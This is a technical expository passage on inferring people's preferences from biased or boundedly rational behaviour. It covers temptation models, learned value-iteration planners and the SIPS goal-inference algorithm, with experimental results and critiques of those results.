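The model gives two explanations for a path that leads towards the café and ends in the donut shop on the way. Either the person's choices are very noisy, or the person is Naive and likes the café somewhat better than donuts. In the street example, the second explanation requires the café to be worth between 8 and 12. Below 8, the Naive person would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and above 12 they would have resisted the donuts. The Sophisticated person's detour requires a narrower range, between 10.7 and 12.

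These narrow ranges affect the answer because an explanation that works for only a few values of the utilities gets a low probability overall, even if it fits perfectly for those values. Evans and colleagues found this effect when the model had no prior information about the person. False beliefs and plain preferences both scored higher than a failure of self-control. For example, someone may have walked to the more distant donut shop because they didn't know the nearer one was open, or because they prefer the distant shop's donuts.

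The most interesting test covers three lunches. The person chooses the donut shop twice, and on another day takes the long way round to the café. An observer who allows only for noise infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as an error. The model that includes the tempted types assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, although the person chose it only once, because the detour matters more than the number of visits. This probability rose further when the researchers lowered the prior probability of high noise.

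They compared these inferences with those of human judges in three experiments.

The first experiment had 120 participants in two groups. They saw the person go to the café twice and were told that the person knew which restaurants were open. They then rated four explanations for a new path. Participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation when the path ended in the donut shop, and to avoiding temptation when the person took the detour. These ratings show that people find such explanations natural, but the participants had already seen evidence of the person's preference for the café, and temptation was among the explanations they were given.

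In the second experiment, 31 participants saw the first path and 40 saw the detour, without any history, and they wrote their own explanations. The researchers sorted these into four categories that the model could represent, and few fell outside them. For example, they counted "he didn't know the nearer shop was open" as believing with probability below 0.15 that it was open. For both paths, the model and the participants agreed on which three of the four categories were the most plausible.

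In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three lunches, and 54 percent inferred that the person preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but it is weak evidence, because 27 people out of 50 could easily have chosen the café by guessing. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points, which already includes an even split, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14. The 54 percent is also a share of people, while the model's 0.59 is a degree of confidence, so the two aren't directly comparable. The experiment does support the idea that people don't simply count lunches, because most of them would then have chosen donuts.

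As with the dots in the maze, the people on the map had no true preferences against which to check the model's or the participants' inferences. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary published by its funder, the Future of Life Institute, explains that the researchers treated human inferences as a "gold standard" because preference-learning algorithms were still primitive. That standard is reasonable for choices about lunch, but less so for the addictions and expensive mistakes that made the problem important, where friends and relatives disagree about what someone really wants. Evans and colleagues' two priorities for future work were to find better ways of evaluating such algorithms and to apply them in more realistic domains.

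### Each bias needs its own planner

Evans and his collaborators added more ways of planning badly in a 2015 companion paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. Kumar lists agents that are "greedy" or "myopic", agents that plan by sampling random futures, and a case of procrastination.

Hyperbolic discounting already produces procrastination, so modeling it needs no new planner. Suppose a chore costs 4 on the day the person does it and brings a benefit of 9 two days later. With k = 1, doing it today is worth −4 + 9/3 = −1, and doing it in three days is worth −4/4 + 9/6 = 0.5. A Naive person therefore decides to do it in three days, and the next day decides to wait three days again. An observer who assumes noisy rationality treats each day of delay as more evidence that the chore isn't worth doing to this person, although it would bring a net benefit of 5. Kumar reports that the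 2015 paper found such an observer's mistakes can become arbitrarily bad, and that finding may refer to cases like this one.

A myopic agent looks only a certain number of steps ahead. Someone who sees three steps up the main street and doesn't discount at all will set off for the donut shop because the café is out of sight. Two steps later the café comes into view, and they walk past the donuts. The Naive person makes the opposite mistake, setting out for the café and getting a donut. If the two shops lay in opposite directions, the myopic person would eat a donut every day and never discover the café. A programmer can produce this agent by making the expected utility function return zero beyond a chosen delay.

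Agents who plan by sampling are harder to model. An agent who estimates the value of each route by imagining a few random futures will sometimes choose badly because the sample was unlucky. To find the probability of a bad choice, the observer has to average over all the samples the agent might have drawn. This is again the nested estimation that Rainforth and colleagues studied, but here it arises because the modeled agent is also sampling.

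Kumar reports that a single, concise model was enough for all these agents, which is a strength of writing people as programs. But a person still chose which failings to include, and the textbook describes many. It separates *cognitive bounds*, such as limited memory and time, from *cognitive biases*, which are errors peculiar to people. Its examples include someone who always plans to finish an assignment early but always finishes it just before the deadline, someone who makes mistakes in long division during an important exam, and a visitor to a large city who forgets where most of the restaurants were and takes an inefficient route a few days later.

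The textbook's example of Fred, a well-informed smoker who wants to quit, counts against explaining biased behavior by false beliefs alone. Such an explanation would be convenient, since there are standard methods for planning with beliefs. Perhaps Fred would briefly believe that smoking is good for him each time he lights a cigarette. But in a POMDP a belief changes only in response to an observation, and it is hard to say what Fred has observed. A craving changes what he wants without giving him new information about cigarettes. The example leaves open whether a craving belongs in the reward function or in the planner, and that choice determines whether the observer counts the craving as something Fred values.

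The difficulty goes beyond smoking. The essay *What are biases anyway*, posted on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to build toy agents with preferences and biases. There were very many ways to do it, and none seemed universal, because the word "bias" covers quite different kinds of mathematical objects. The table shows what some common biases change in a planner, and how many updates one plan would take in the 14 by 14 neighborhood with 20 steps.

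| Bias | Change to the planner | What the observer must also infer | Updates per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about ten shops | It plans over states of knowledge | The starting beliefs | 1.2 billion |
| Temptation | It keeps separate values for each delay | Type and discount strength | 205,800 |
| Short-sightedness | It stops after a few steps | How far the person looks | 19,600 at most |
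| Aversion to risk | It gives bad outcomes extra weight | How averse the person is | 19,600 |
| Wrong idea of what actions do | It uses the person's own rules for moving between states | Those rules | 19,600 |
| Planning in routines | It adds ready-made sequences of moves to the list of actions | Which routines the person knows | 19,600, plus at least 3,920 per routine |
| Habit with occasional deliberation | A fast habit acts unless a slower planner overrides it | The habit and the cost of overriding it | About 19,600 |

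Some of these biases, such as short-sightedness, take little computation to model. Value iteration extends the plan by one step per sweep, so the table after five sweeps gives the plan of someone who looks five steps ahead. One run of 20 sweeps gives all 20 degrees of short-sightedness. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* uses a related idea, in which a hidden variable controls how long the person's planning algorithm runs, and the observer infers that variable together with the person's goals.

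With other biases, planning takes no more computation than usual, but there are far more hypotheses. A person who is wrong about what their actions do might be wrong in one simple way, such as expecting every step to go slightly to the left. Or they might be wrong about each action on each square, which gives 980 separate things to infer. Risk aversion adds only one number to infer, but it has no effect when every action has a certain outcome, so the observer needs to see the person make choices with uncertain outcomes.

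People can also have several of these biases at once. If each of the seven can be present or absent, there are 128 possible planners. If each can be absent or present at one of five strengths, there are 6⁷, or about 280,000. The observer also has to consider the possible reward functions for each planner.

The programmer also has to decide how the biases interact. For example, if a Sophisticated person can see only three steps ahead, the programmer must decide whether they know that a donut shop four steps away will tempt them. If the person holds false beliefs, the programmer must decide whether they foresee correcting those beliefs on the way. Each decision changes which actions are probable, and therefore what the observer concludes about the person's values. If the list of biases omits the person's real one, the observer will attribute its effects to something on the list.

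### Faster enumeration

Much of the computation in these models can run in parallel because the score of one hypothesis doesn't depend on the others. A graphics processor can therefore score thousands of hypotheses at once. The programming language memo, designed for models of people reasoning about one another, exploits this parallelism by compiling a model into operations on whole arrays of numbers.

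*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a second advantage of memo, which is that it prevents some mistakes in writing the planner. A WebPPL programmer can write almost any computation, including one that no theory of how minds work would allow. For instance, a programmer might accidentally let a walker plan using the true state of the world instead of her beliefs, so that she turns away from a closed café before she could have seen that it was closed. WebPPL would run this program without an error. The rules of memo restrict programmers to models that are consistent with our ordinary understanding of other minds, and the paper argues that these rules amount to a formal theory of that understanding. Programs translate almost one to one between the two languages, so a researcher can carry over an existing WebPPL model.

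This protection helps someone combining several biases by hand, when such slips are easy to make and hard to notice. It doesn't help them choose the biases, and a model that follows all the rules can still be wrong about a particular person.

Faster computation also helps only to a point, because each added unknown multiplies the number of combinations to enumerate. If a compiler and a graphics processor together made enumeration a thousand times faster, the neighborhood with eight kinds of shop would take about 12 minutes instead of eight and a half days. The one in which people have to find out which of ten shops are open would take about seven and a half minutes instead of five days. Adding three more unknowns with ten levels each would return both to their original running times.

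## Learning the biased planner from data

Enumeration only considers the biases that someone has written down. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer whose list includes hyperbolic discounting but not underestimating the work might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a system acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

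Shah and colleagues treated the planner as an unknown function that takes a map of the world and a reward function and returns a policy, and they fitted a neural network to it. The network's weights would then contain the biases, so nobody would have to list them beforehand.

### A planner made of filters

They used a network from *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016). On a grid, value iteration takes a weighted sum over neighboring squares for each action, then keeps the value of the best action. Image-recognition networks already contain both operations. A *convolution* slides a small *filter*, here a 3-by-3 block of numbers, across a picture and takes a weighted sum at each point. *Max-pooling* keeps the largest of several results. If the picture is a map of rewards and values, and each action has its own filter, a convolution gives the Q-values and max-pooling gives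 the updated values. A *value iteration network* (VIN) repeats these two operations K times, which amounts to K sweeps of value iteration.

Suppose a step to the right succeeds eight times in ten and otherwise slips up or down. The filter for that step has a weight of 0.8 on the square to the right and 0.1 on each of the squares above and below. An overconfident person might plan as if the weights were 0.96 and 0.02. The weights are adjustable, so a VIN can learn either set from examples.

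This design is less suited to modeling temptation. A VIN uses the same filters in every layer, so it shrinks a reward by the same factor for each extra step of distance, while hyperbolic discounting shrinks it by a different factor at each delay. In a podcast interview, Shah said that his networks could not compute the simulated biases exactly but would get very close (Filan, 2020).

Tamar and colleagues trained VINs to copy optimal moves on random grids with obstacles and tested them on new grids. On grids of 28 by 28 squares, a VIN reached the goal 97 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for an ordinary convolutional network.

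### From actions back to rewards

A VIN is a *differentiable planner*, which means that a program can calculate how a small change in any reward or weight would change the probability of the observed actions. These slopes make up the *gradient*. In the corridor, with a café worth 4 and a donut worth 3, a step left has a probability of 0.27. If the person steps left, a small increase in the donut reward raises the Q-value of that step by the same amount and its log probability by 0.73 times that amount. An equal increase in the café reward lowers the log probability by just as much. The program adds a tenth of each slope to the corresponding reward, which changes the donut reward to 3.07 and the café reward to 3.93. Then it plans again and repeats the process.

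Gradient descent still runs the planner once for every guess, but the number of guesses no longer multiplies with each new unknown. Enumerating ten reward levels on each of 196 squares would mean considering 10¹⁹⁶ hypotheses. Gradient descent adjusts all 196 rewards at once, and calculating the gradient takes about as long as calculating the plan. However, it produces a single best guess instead of a posterior, so the observer can't tell how much to trust the result.

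### Narrowing down the planner

If the planner can be any function at all, the data can't identify the reward. A planner that ignores its reward function and always returns the observed policy fits the data equally well with every reward function. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the *demonstrator*, the agent whose behavior the program observes, plans in the same way on all similar grids. Shah told Filan that he couldn't say formally what "the same way" means, because any collection of planners can count as one planner that behaves differently on different grids. In practice, they used one network for all the grids and relied on its tendency toward simple solutions.

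This still leaves a serious ambiguity, because a demonstrator who maximizes a reward function behaves exactly like one who minimizes its negative. Shah and colleagues tried two ways of resolving it. The *known-rewards method* assumes that the observer knows what the demonstrator wants on some of the grids:

1. On those grids, the program holds the rewards fixed and adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the demonstrator's policies.
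2. On the other grids, it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards until the network reproduces the policies there.

The *near-optimal method* uses no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator plans reasonably well:

1. The program simulates optimal agents on random grids and trains the network to copy them.
2. It holds the weights fixed and makes a first estimate of the real demonstrator's rewards.
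3. It then adjusts the weights and the rewards together.

The near-optimal method relies only on the starting point to keep the planner close to optimal. Filan suggested penalizing the network for moving away from the optimal weights, and Shah agreed that this would be easier to control. Shah had used the starting point because it was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work.

The known-rewards method needs tasks in which it's clear what people want. Filan mentioned paying people in lottery tickets, as some economists do, because two tickets are worth twice as much as one to someone who maximizes expected utility. But that assumes people judge probabilities correctly, and misjudging them is one of the biases the method is supposed to discover.

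### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues generated random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven rewarded squares. At least half of each grid was open, and any move could fail and send the agent sideways. They simulated an optimal agent and five biased ones: Naive, Sophisticated, myopic, overconfident and underconfident. They also simulated a noisy version of each, which followed the Boltzmann rule.

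For each demonstrator, the program received 8,000 demonstrations, each a full policy rather than a single walk. The known-rewards method used 7,000 of them, with their rewards, to learn the planner, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The near-optimal method received all 8,000 without rewards, plus 7,000 simulated optimal policies. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained one VIN to copy optimal agents and another to copy Boltzmann agents, then used each to infer rewards without training the planner further.

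They scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred and measuring the percentage of the attainable true reward that the plan collected. They averaged the results over ten random seeds. The table gives these percentages, along with separate averages for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

| Planner used for inference | All twelve | Without noise | With noise |
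|---|---|---|---|
| VIN trained on optimal agents | 67.0 | 87 | 47 |
| VIN trained on Boltzmann agents | 79.7 | 75 | 85 |
| Known-rewards method | 89.5 | 87 | 92 |
| Near-optimal method | 86.4 | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planner, no VIN | 71.9 | 96 | 48 |

Both methods that learned the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption about it. Most of this advantage came from not having to guess whether the demonstrator was noisy. For demonstrators without noise, learning the planner was no better than assuming an optimal one.

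Learning the bias with the known-rewards method clearly improved results for the noisy tempted agents. This method scored 98.5 percent on the noisy Naive agent and 98.8 percent on the noisy Sophisticated one, while the VIN trained on Boltzmann agents scored 77.3 and 74.5 percent. The near-optimal method could also learn about temptation, but it scored 75.8 and 77.0 percent, almost no better than the VIN trained on Boltzmann agents.

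It is also fairly easy to score well. Shah told Filan that the score mostly depended on finding the square with the highest reward. An observer who found the café and misjudged everything else would score well, but would have little basis for predicting what the person would do if the café closed.

Without the optimal starting point, joint training of the planner and rewards led to only 2.6 percent of the attainable reward. Yet the learned planner and rewards predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions better than those from the near-optimal method. On grids with the same rewards but different walls, they were correct 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.6 percent for the near-optimal method. Predicting someone's actions well therefore does not show that the inferred reward is right.

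### Wrong noise and wrong bias

To measure the loss from using a VIN, Shah and colleagues replaced it with exact value iteration, smoothed so that gradients could pass through it. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1 percent and the known-rewards method 86.9 percent. The paper's text gives 86.2 percent for the near-optimal method, but its table lists that figure under a variant that alternates between training the planner and the rewards. The table gives 88.5 percent for joint training, which is the method as they describe it.

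They concluded that the loss from approximate planning "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. That word is too strong for their averages, which show a loss of about 11 points with known rewards and a gain of about 10 over the better fixed assumption. The loss was also measured with a demonstrator whose planning matched the exact planner's assumptions, which is the easiest case for the exact planner.

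The exact planner included none of the five biases, but it still scored between 96 and 99 percent on the Naive, Sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident agents without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that an optimal model can do well on such agents because an observer who assumes optimality can identify the best square as long as the agent eventually reaches it. The score fell to 87.5 percent on the myopic agent, which may never see the best square.

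In these experiments, a wrong assumption about noise generally lowered scores more than a wrong assumption about bias. The exact planner's score fell to 8.7 percent on an agent that was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise. It scored the same on the noisy overconfident agent and about 48 percent on the two noisy tempted ones, though it still scored 92.1 percent on the noisy underconfident agent. A model that assumes too few random mistakes probably has to explain them with rewards that don't exist.

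Shah and colleagues didn't report results for an exact planner with the right kind of noise. Shah told Filan that someone who assumed Boltzmann noise wouldn't need a VIN and would do better than the VIN trained on Boltzmann agents. The experiments therefore don't show whether learning the planner beats exact planning with the usual choice rule. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives some reason to doubt that it does. In simulations and a study with real people, reward learning got much worse when the model overestimated how rational people are. Fitting the noise level to human data improved reward learning, even when people had systematic biases.

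### Why the network planned badly

Part of the loss came from the network's depth. Each layer carries information about a reward one square further, and Shah and colleagues used ten layers on grids where a walk between opposite corners takes 26 steps even without walls. Tamar and colleagues had chosen the number of layers in proportion to the size of the grid, and used 20 layers on 16-by-16 grids in their reinforcement learning runs. Shah told Filan that the horizon he used was probably too short for exact value iteration. The planner was therefore somewhat myopic whatever the demonstrator was like. When a demonstrator set off for a distant reward, the program could fit that behavior most easily by placing a reward nearby.

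Walls also caused trouble because a VIN applies the same filters at every square, so the filters can't express that a step to the right does nothing when there is a wall on the right. The network can only discourage moves into walls by giving the walls very low rewards. According to *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), VINs don't fully learn to rule out impossible moves, and they often get stuck at squares that seem better than all their neighbors. Shah and colleagues had to add a layer to the part of the network that processes the reward before the network learned to plan well on their grids.

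Inferring rewards also requires a more accurate planner than choosing actions does. When Shah set the network's weights by hand to encode value iteration, it chose the right actions, but its Q-values were too close together, for instance 3.3 for the best action and 3.25 for the next. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, an agent choosing between those two would take the better one only 51 percent of the time. If the demonstrator always takes it, gradient descent has to change the rewards to fit the demonstrations. Errors in the planner therefore distort the inferred reward, just as an unmodeled bias would.

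### Better planners and little human data

Differentiable planners have improved a great deal since 2019. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) let the filters vary from square to square according to the map, which directly addresses the problem of walls. They also trained the shallower layers directly to give correct answers on short routes, which need fewer sweeps. This helps the training signal get through a very deep network. Their 5,000-layer network solved nearly all 100-by-100 mazes, while the original VIN solved fewer than 40 percent. However, they trained it on shortest paths, and nobody appears to have tested whether such a network can learn a biased planner as easily as an optimal one, or whether it recovers rewards better than Shah and colleagues' VIN did.

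In *Supervised Reward Inference*, the closest follow-up, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also start from examples of behavior with known rewards, but they train a network to predict rewards directly from behavior. Their method therefore needs neither an approximate planner nor a search for rewards at test time. They report near-ceiling performance on Shah and colleagues' benchmark and also applied the method to simulated robot-arm tasks, while Shah and colleagues' approach has not been applied beyond small grids. The method relies on the new behavior coming from the same kind of agent as the training examples. It also needs examples with known rewards, which are easy to produce in a simulation but much harder to collect from people.

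Other researchers have kept a learned planner but written the model of the bias by hand. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who plan with only some of the objects on the road in mind and may have a habit of ignoring, say, ice. Ten objects allow 1,024 selections, each with its own plan. Instead of computing every plan separately, they trained one driving network in advance and hid objects from its input. They used it to estimate attentional biases in road scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, but with simulated drivers and a known reward function. In a simpler grid version, they recovered a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars, because parked cars are so dangerous that drivers consider them even if they have a habit of ignoring them.

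No published work up to October 2026 seems to fit a learned planner like Shah and colleagues' to the behavior of real people. One reason may be the amount of data needed. The known-rewards method learned from 7,000 full policies on grids with at least 98 open squares, or some 686,000 choices by one unchanging demonstrator whose rewards the observer knew. People also change as they practice, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning people's suboptimality assume a fixed policy. Recent work in robotics still uses adjustable noise. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, uses one set of rationality parameters for people's unguided demonstrations and another for those they give after being prompted to attend to particular features.

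## Planning only as far as the agent does

Shah and colleagues' learned planner still produced a complete policy for every guess at the reward, and few people plan that thoroughly. Someone walking to lunch works out part of a route, follows it, and plans again when that part ends or they find the café closed. An observer who models the walker this way only has to plan as far as the walker did. The approach grew out of earlier work that used software to find a single route to a goal instead of a complete policy.

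### Two planner calls for each goal

A *classical planner* takes a starting state, a goal and a list of actions whose effects are certain, and searches for an efficient sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. It decides which states to try next with a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of the distance left to the goal, rather than computing a Q-value for every state. It can therefore leave most of a large world unexplored.

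Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, used classical planners to infer someone's goal from some of their actions. From a list of possible goals, their program keeps those for which an optimal plan contains the observed actions in the observed order. To check a goal, it plans for the goal alone, then plans again with the observed actions as extra requirements. If the second plan is as good as the first, the goal stays on the list. The observer doesn't have to see every action, because the planner fills in the missing ones.

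In one test, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of about 20 words, and a program inferred the word from the agent's actions. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, each problem took 20 to 24 minutes on average. A faster planner without that guarantee took 8 to 24 seconds. The goals it kept as possible overlapped with the exact list by 59 to 96 percent, depending on how much of the plan the program was given.

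The rule leaves no room for mistakes. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an agent on an 11-by-11 grid who heads for one of six goals by a slightly indirect path. No shortest route to any of the goals fits that path, so the rule eliminates all six, including the right one. They replaced it with a probability:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

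Δ is the lowest cost of any plan for goal G that includes the observed actions O, minus the lowest cost of any plan for G that doesn't. After six steps on the grid, Δ is 3.17 for one goal and 0.83 for another. With β = 1, the likelihood of the path is 0.04 under the first goal and 0.30 under the second, so the observer favors the second without ruling out the first.

Each goal takes two planner calls, so a problem with 20 possible words takes 40 calls. On the block-stacking problems, they took 20 to 35 minutes with an exact planner and 53 seconds with a greedy one that stops at the first plan it finds. Given the whole plan, the exact version always included the right word among its top choices, and the greedy version did so in 73 percent of problems.

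This method needs only the costs of a few plans, whereas Baker and colleagues' method needs a stored Q-value for every state, action and goal. But Δ changes with every new action, so an observer who wants an up-to-date answer has to plan again for every goal at every step. The method also fails after an irreversible mistake. If someone drops the café's only key down a drain, they have no plan for getting in, so the formula gives the café a probability of zero, even if they had plainly been heading there.

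### An agent with a budget

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, dealt with both problems by changing the model of the agent. Their agent is *boundedly rational*, which means that it tries to plan well but can only afford a limited amount of planning. It behaves as follows:

1. It has one goal from a list, such as getting the blue gem in a maze.
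2. When it has no plan for its next step, it draws a random budget, which limits how many states it will consider.
3. It searches for a way to the goal until it has used up the budget. It then adopts the route to the last state it picked, even if that state is still far from the goal.
4. It follows this partial plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, then returns to step 2.

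The program draws a budget as if, after each state, the agent either carried on, with probability 0.95, or felt like stopping. The search ends the second time the agent feels like stopping. This gives an average budget of 38 states and makes very long searches rare.

The agent searches with a randomized version of A*, a standard algorithm that scores each state by adding the cost of reaching it to the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. Ordinary A* continues from the state with the lowest total, but this agent picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−total/γ), where γ sets the amount of noise. With γ = 0.1, the value in most of the experiments, the agent is about 22,000 times less likely to pick a state whose total is one step higher. Most of its mistakes therefore come from stopping too early or from a misleading heuristic.

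Such mistakes last longer than those caused by Boltzmann noise. Under the Boltzmann rule, someone who takes five steps in a wrong direction has made five separate errors. If each has a probability of 0.27, as in the corridor, the walk has a probability of about 0.0014. A person who plans in stages can make one bad plan and follow it for all five steps, so the walk is as probable as that plan.

The agent also differs from the short-sighted person described earlier, who ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps. In a maze where only the gem is worth anything, that person would have no reason to move unless the gem was within that range. An agent with a heuristic can head in roughly the right direction long before its search reaches the gem.

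### Guesses that carry a plan

The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is a form of *sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC). SMC represents the posterior with a set of weighted guesses, called *particles*, and updates them as each observation arrives. In SIPS, each particle contains a goal and a partial plan that an agent with that goal might be following.

1. The program gives each particle a goal, an empty plan and a weight of 1. The timed experiments used ten particles per goal.
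2. At each time step, it moves every particle one step along its plan. If a plan has run out, the program draws a budget and searches, exactly as the agent would.
3. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation, given where the particle's plan has put the agent.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it *resamples*. It draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, which copies the good guesses and drops the bad ones.
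5. It may then *rejuvenate* the particles by proposing a change to each one. It either proposes a new goal near the agent's present position and simulates a fresh path to it, or replans from about the point where the particle's path parted from the observed one. It accepts or rejects each proposal by the same kind of probability ratio as PolicyWalk, the MCMC sampler described earlier.

The probability of a goal at any moment is the share of the total weight on particles with that goal.

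The program treats observed positions as slightly unreliable, so a wrong prediction lowers a particle's weight without reducing it to zero. If a particle puts the agent one square away from its observed position, the particle's weight falls by a factor of about 3,000 in that step.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from step 2. If partial plans last ten timesteps on average, only about one particle in ten needs a new search at each timestep. With 30 particles spread across three goals and an average budget of 38 states, the first round of searches covers about 1,140 states. Value iteration in the same maze would sweep through about 100,000 states many times for every goal.

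### A wasted key

The maze holds a red, a yellow and a blue gem, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and works only once. In one test case, the agent wants the blue gem. It picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze, and uses its only key on the first of the doors to the blue gem. It is now stuck because it needed the two keys at the bottom.

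A particle in this run might start with the blue gem as its goal and draw a small budget. The heuristic measures the distance to the gem but ignores doors, and the search returns a plan to fetch the nearest key. The agent does fetch that key, but particles with other goals predicted the same action, since a key is useful for any gem behind a door. The three gems therefore stay about equally likely.

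When the plan runs out, the program draws another small budget for the particle. The new search is too short to show that reaching the blue gem takes more than one key. Because the heuristic ignores doors, opening the first one counts as progress, so the particle's new plan is to unlock it. Meanwhile, the agent walks past the red gem's door. Particles whose goal is the red gem had predicted a turn there, so their weights drop sharply. When the program resamples, it makes more copies of the blue particle.

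Another particle might also have the blue gem as its goal but draw a budget of several hundred states. Its search would find the keys at the bottom of the maze, so it would predict that the agent goes to collect them. The agent doesn't, so this particle loses its weight too. The surviving particles combine the right goal with a short search, even after the agent has wasted its key.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two other methods on this case, and both did worse. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a Boltzmann agent, gave the red gem the highest probability. Its probabilities stopped changing once the key was gone, because the agent could no longer reach any gem. A version of Ramírez and Geffner's method ended with equal probabilities for all three gems, although it had already ruled out the red one.

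Rejuvenation is useful when the agent corrects a mistake. In another example, the agent takes one key, leaves a second behind, opens a door, and then turns back for the second key. Until it turns back, the yellow gem is the best explanation of its actions, and resampling may have removed most of the particles with the blue gem as the goal. Rejuvenation can reintroduce the blue gem as a possible goal, but it takes extra planning and is hard to tune, so the researchers left it out of the timed experiments.

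### Seconds per step

For the timed comparison, the baseline ran value iteration for every goal in advance. In the larger worlds, ordinary sweeps often failed to converge even after a million iterations, so the baseline updated randomly chosen states instead and stopped after 250,000 iterations. The table gives the seconds each method took before the first observation and its average seconds per step, with the startup time spread over the whole path.

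| Task | States | Goals | SIPS, start | SIPS, per step | Baseline, start | Baseline, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 3 | 13.0 | 2.55 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | about 10⁵ | 3 | 3.3 | 0.86 | 3,326 | 154 |
| Block words | about 10⁵ | 5 | 20.8 | 4.15 | 687 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion detection | about 10³⁰ | 20 | 375 | 28 | 18,038 | 1,069 |

In the taxi task, where a driver carries a passenger across a tiny grid, SIPS was 16 times slower per step than the baseline. The task has only 125 states, so the baseline could quickly fill a table and then look up the answers. In the doors-and-keys maze, the baseline spent 55 minutes computing before the first observation, while SIPS spent about three seconds. In the intrusion detection task, where an attacker works towards one of 20 combinations of attacks on up to ten servers, the baseline took five hours to start and SIPS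 took about six minutes.

Even with five hours, the baseline did no better than guessing on the intrusion and maze problems. Three quarters of the way through each path, it ranked the right goal first in 5 percent of the intrusion problems and 33 percent of the maze problems, compared with 87 and 74 percent for SIPS. In the taxi task, where value iteration converged, the baseline was more accurate than SIPS, at 92 percent against 67.

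The ratios of running times are only rough, because the two programs were written in different languages and ran on different computers. The number of states visited, which doesn't depend on the computer, was about 2,100 per problem for SIPS in the maze and 250,000 for the baseline. In intrusion detection, it was 13,300 for SIPS and 250,000 for the baseline.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave the baseline an unfair advantage by letting it see all the test paths beforehand and update only the states on them. It then took 98 seconds to start on intrusion detection and ranked the right goal first every time. It was faster per step than SIPS on every task except the maze. No real observer could use this baseline, but its speed suggests that much of the value iteration in these tasks updates states that nobody will visit. SIPS avoids most of those states without seeing the paths in advance.

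The version of Ramírez and Geffner's method was a stronger baseline. It ranked the right goal first more often than SIPS in almost every comparison, including on indirect paths. Late in the indirect maze paths, it was right in 83 percent of problems, compared with 70 percent for SIPS. Its main weakness is handling irreversible mistakes, and most of the tasks had none. But it had to plan for every goal at every step. On indirect paths in intrusion detection, that took an average of 330 seconds per step, compared with 27 for SIPS.

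### People as judges and as test subjects

In a pilot study, people watched ten paths through the maze and rated how likely each gem was at regular points along the way. Six of the paths were indirect or ended in failure. SIPS's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.51 for the baseline that was given the paths in advance. But the study was very small, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the appendix. The researchers had also designed the paths to include the kinds of mistake that SIPS models and the baseline doesn't.

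The timing and accuracy results have a similar weakness. The optimal paths came from an ordinary A* search, but the indirect paths came from the same agent model that SIPS assumed, with the same settings. To find out how much this match helped SIPS, the researchers kept its settings and changed the source of the behavior. The table shows how often SIPS ranked the right goal first, three quarters of the way through the path.

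| Source of the behavior | Doors, keys and gems | Block words |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed agent | 73% | 87% |
| The same agent with a smaller budget | 53% | 70% |
| A Boltzmann agent | 58% | 82% |
| An optimal agent | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |
| Guessing | 33% | 20% |

SIPS was less accurate in most cases when agents' behavior didn't match its assumptions, but it always did better than chance. Some of the errors came from behavior that would be hard for any method to interpret. For example, block-stacking agents with a crude heuristic behaved so randomly that SIPS found the right word in only 37 percent of cases even when it assumed the same heuristic.

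The human results are encouraging, though each person contributed only 15 paths per task. The researchers recorded a path once the person had reached the goal, so these tests apparently left out failed plans, the case in which SIPS differs most from the other methods. A follow-up by Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, studied mistakes directly. Zhi-Xuan, a co-author, writes in *Research Statement* that its model matched the flexible inferences human observers make when plans fail, and that standard algorithms could not.

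### Hundreds of possible goals

SIPS makes each plan shorter, but it still needs particles for every goal, which becomes a problem when there are many goals. With nine to eleven lettered blocks, an agent can spell 150 to 800 English words. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, calculate that exact inference takes time proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B the search budget per step and T the number of steps. The time for any one goal is modest, but the total grows with each possible word.

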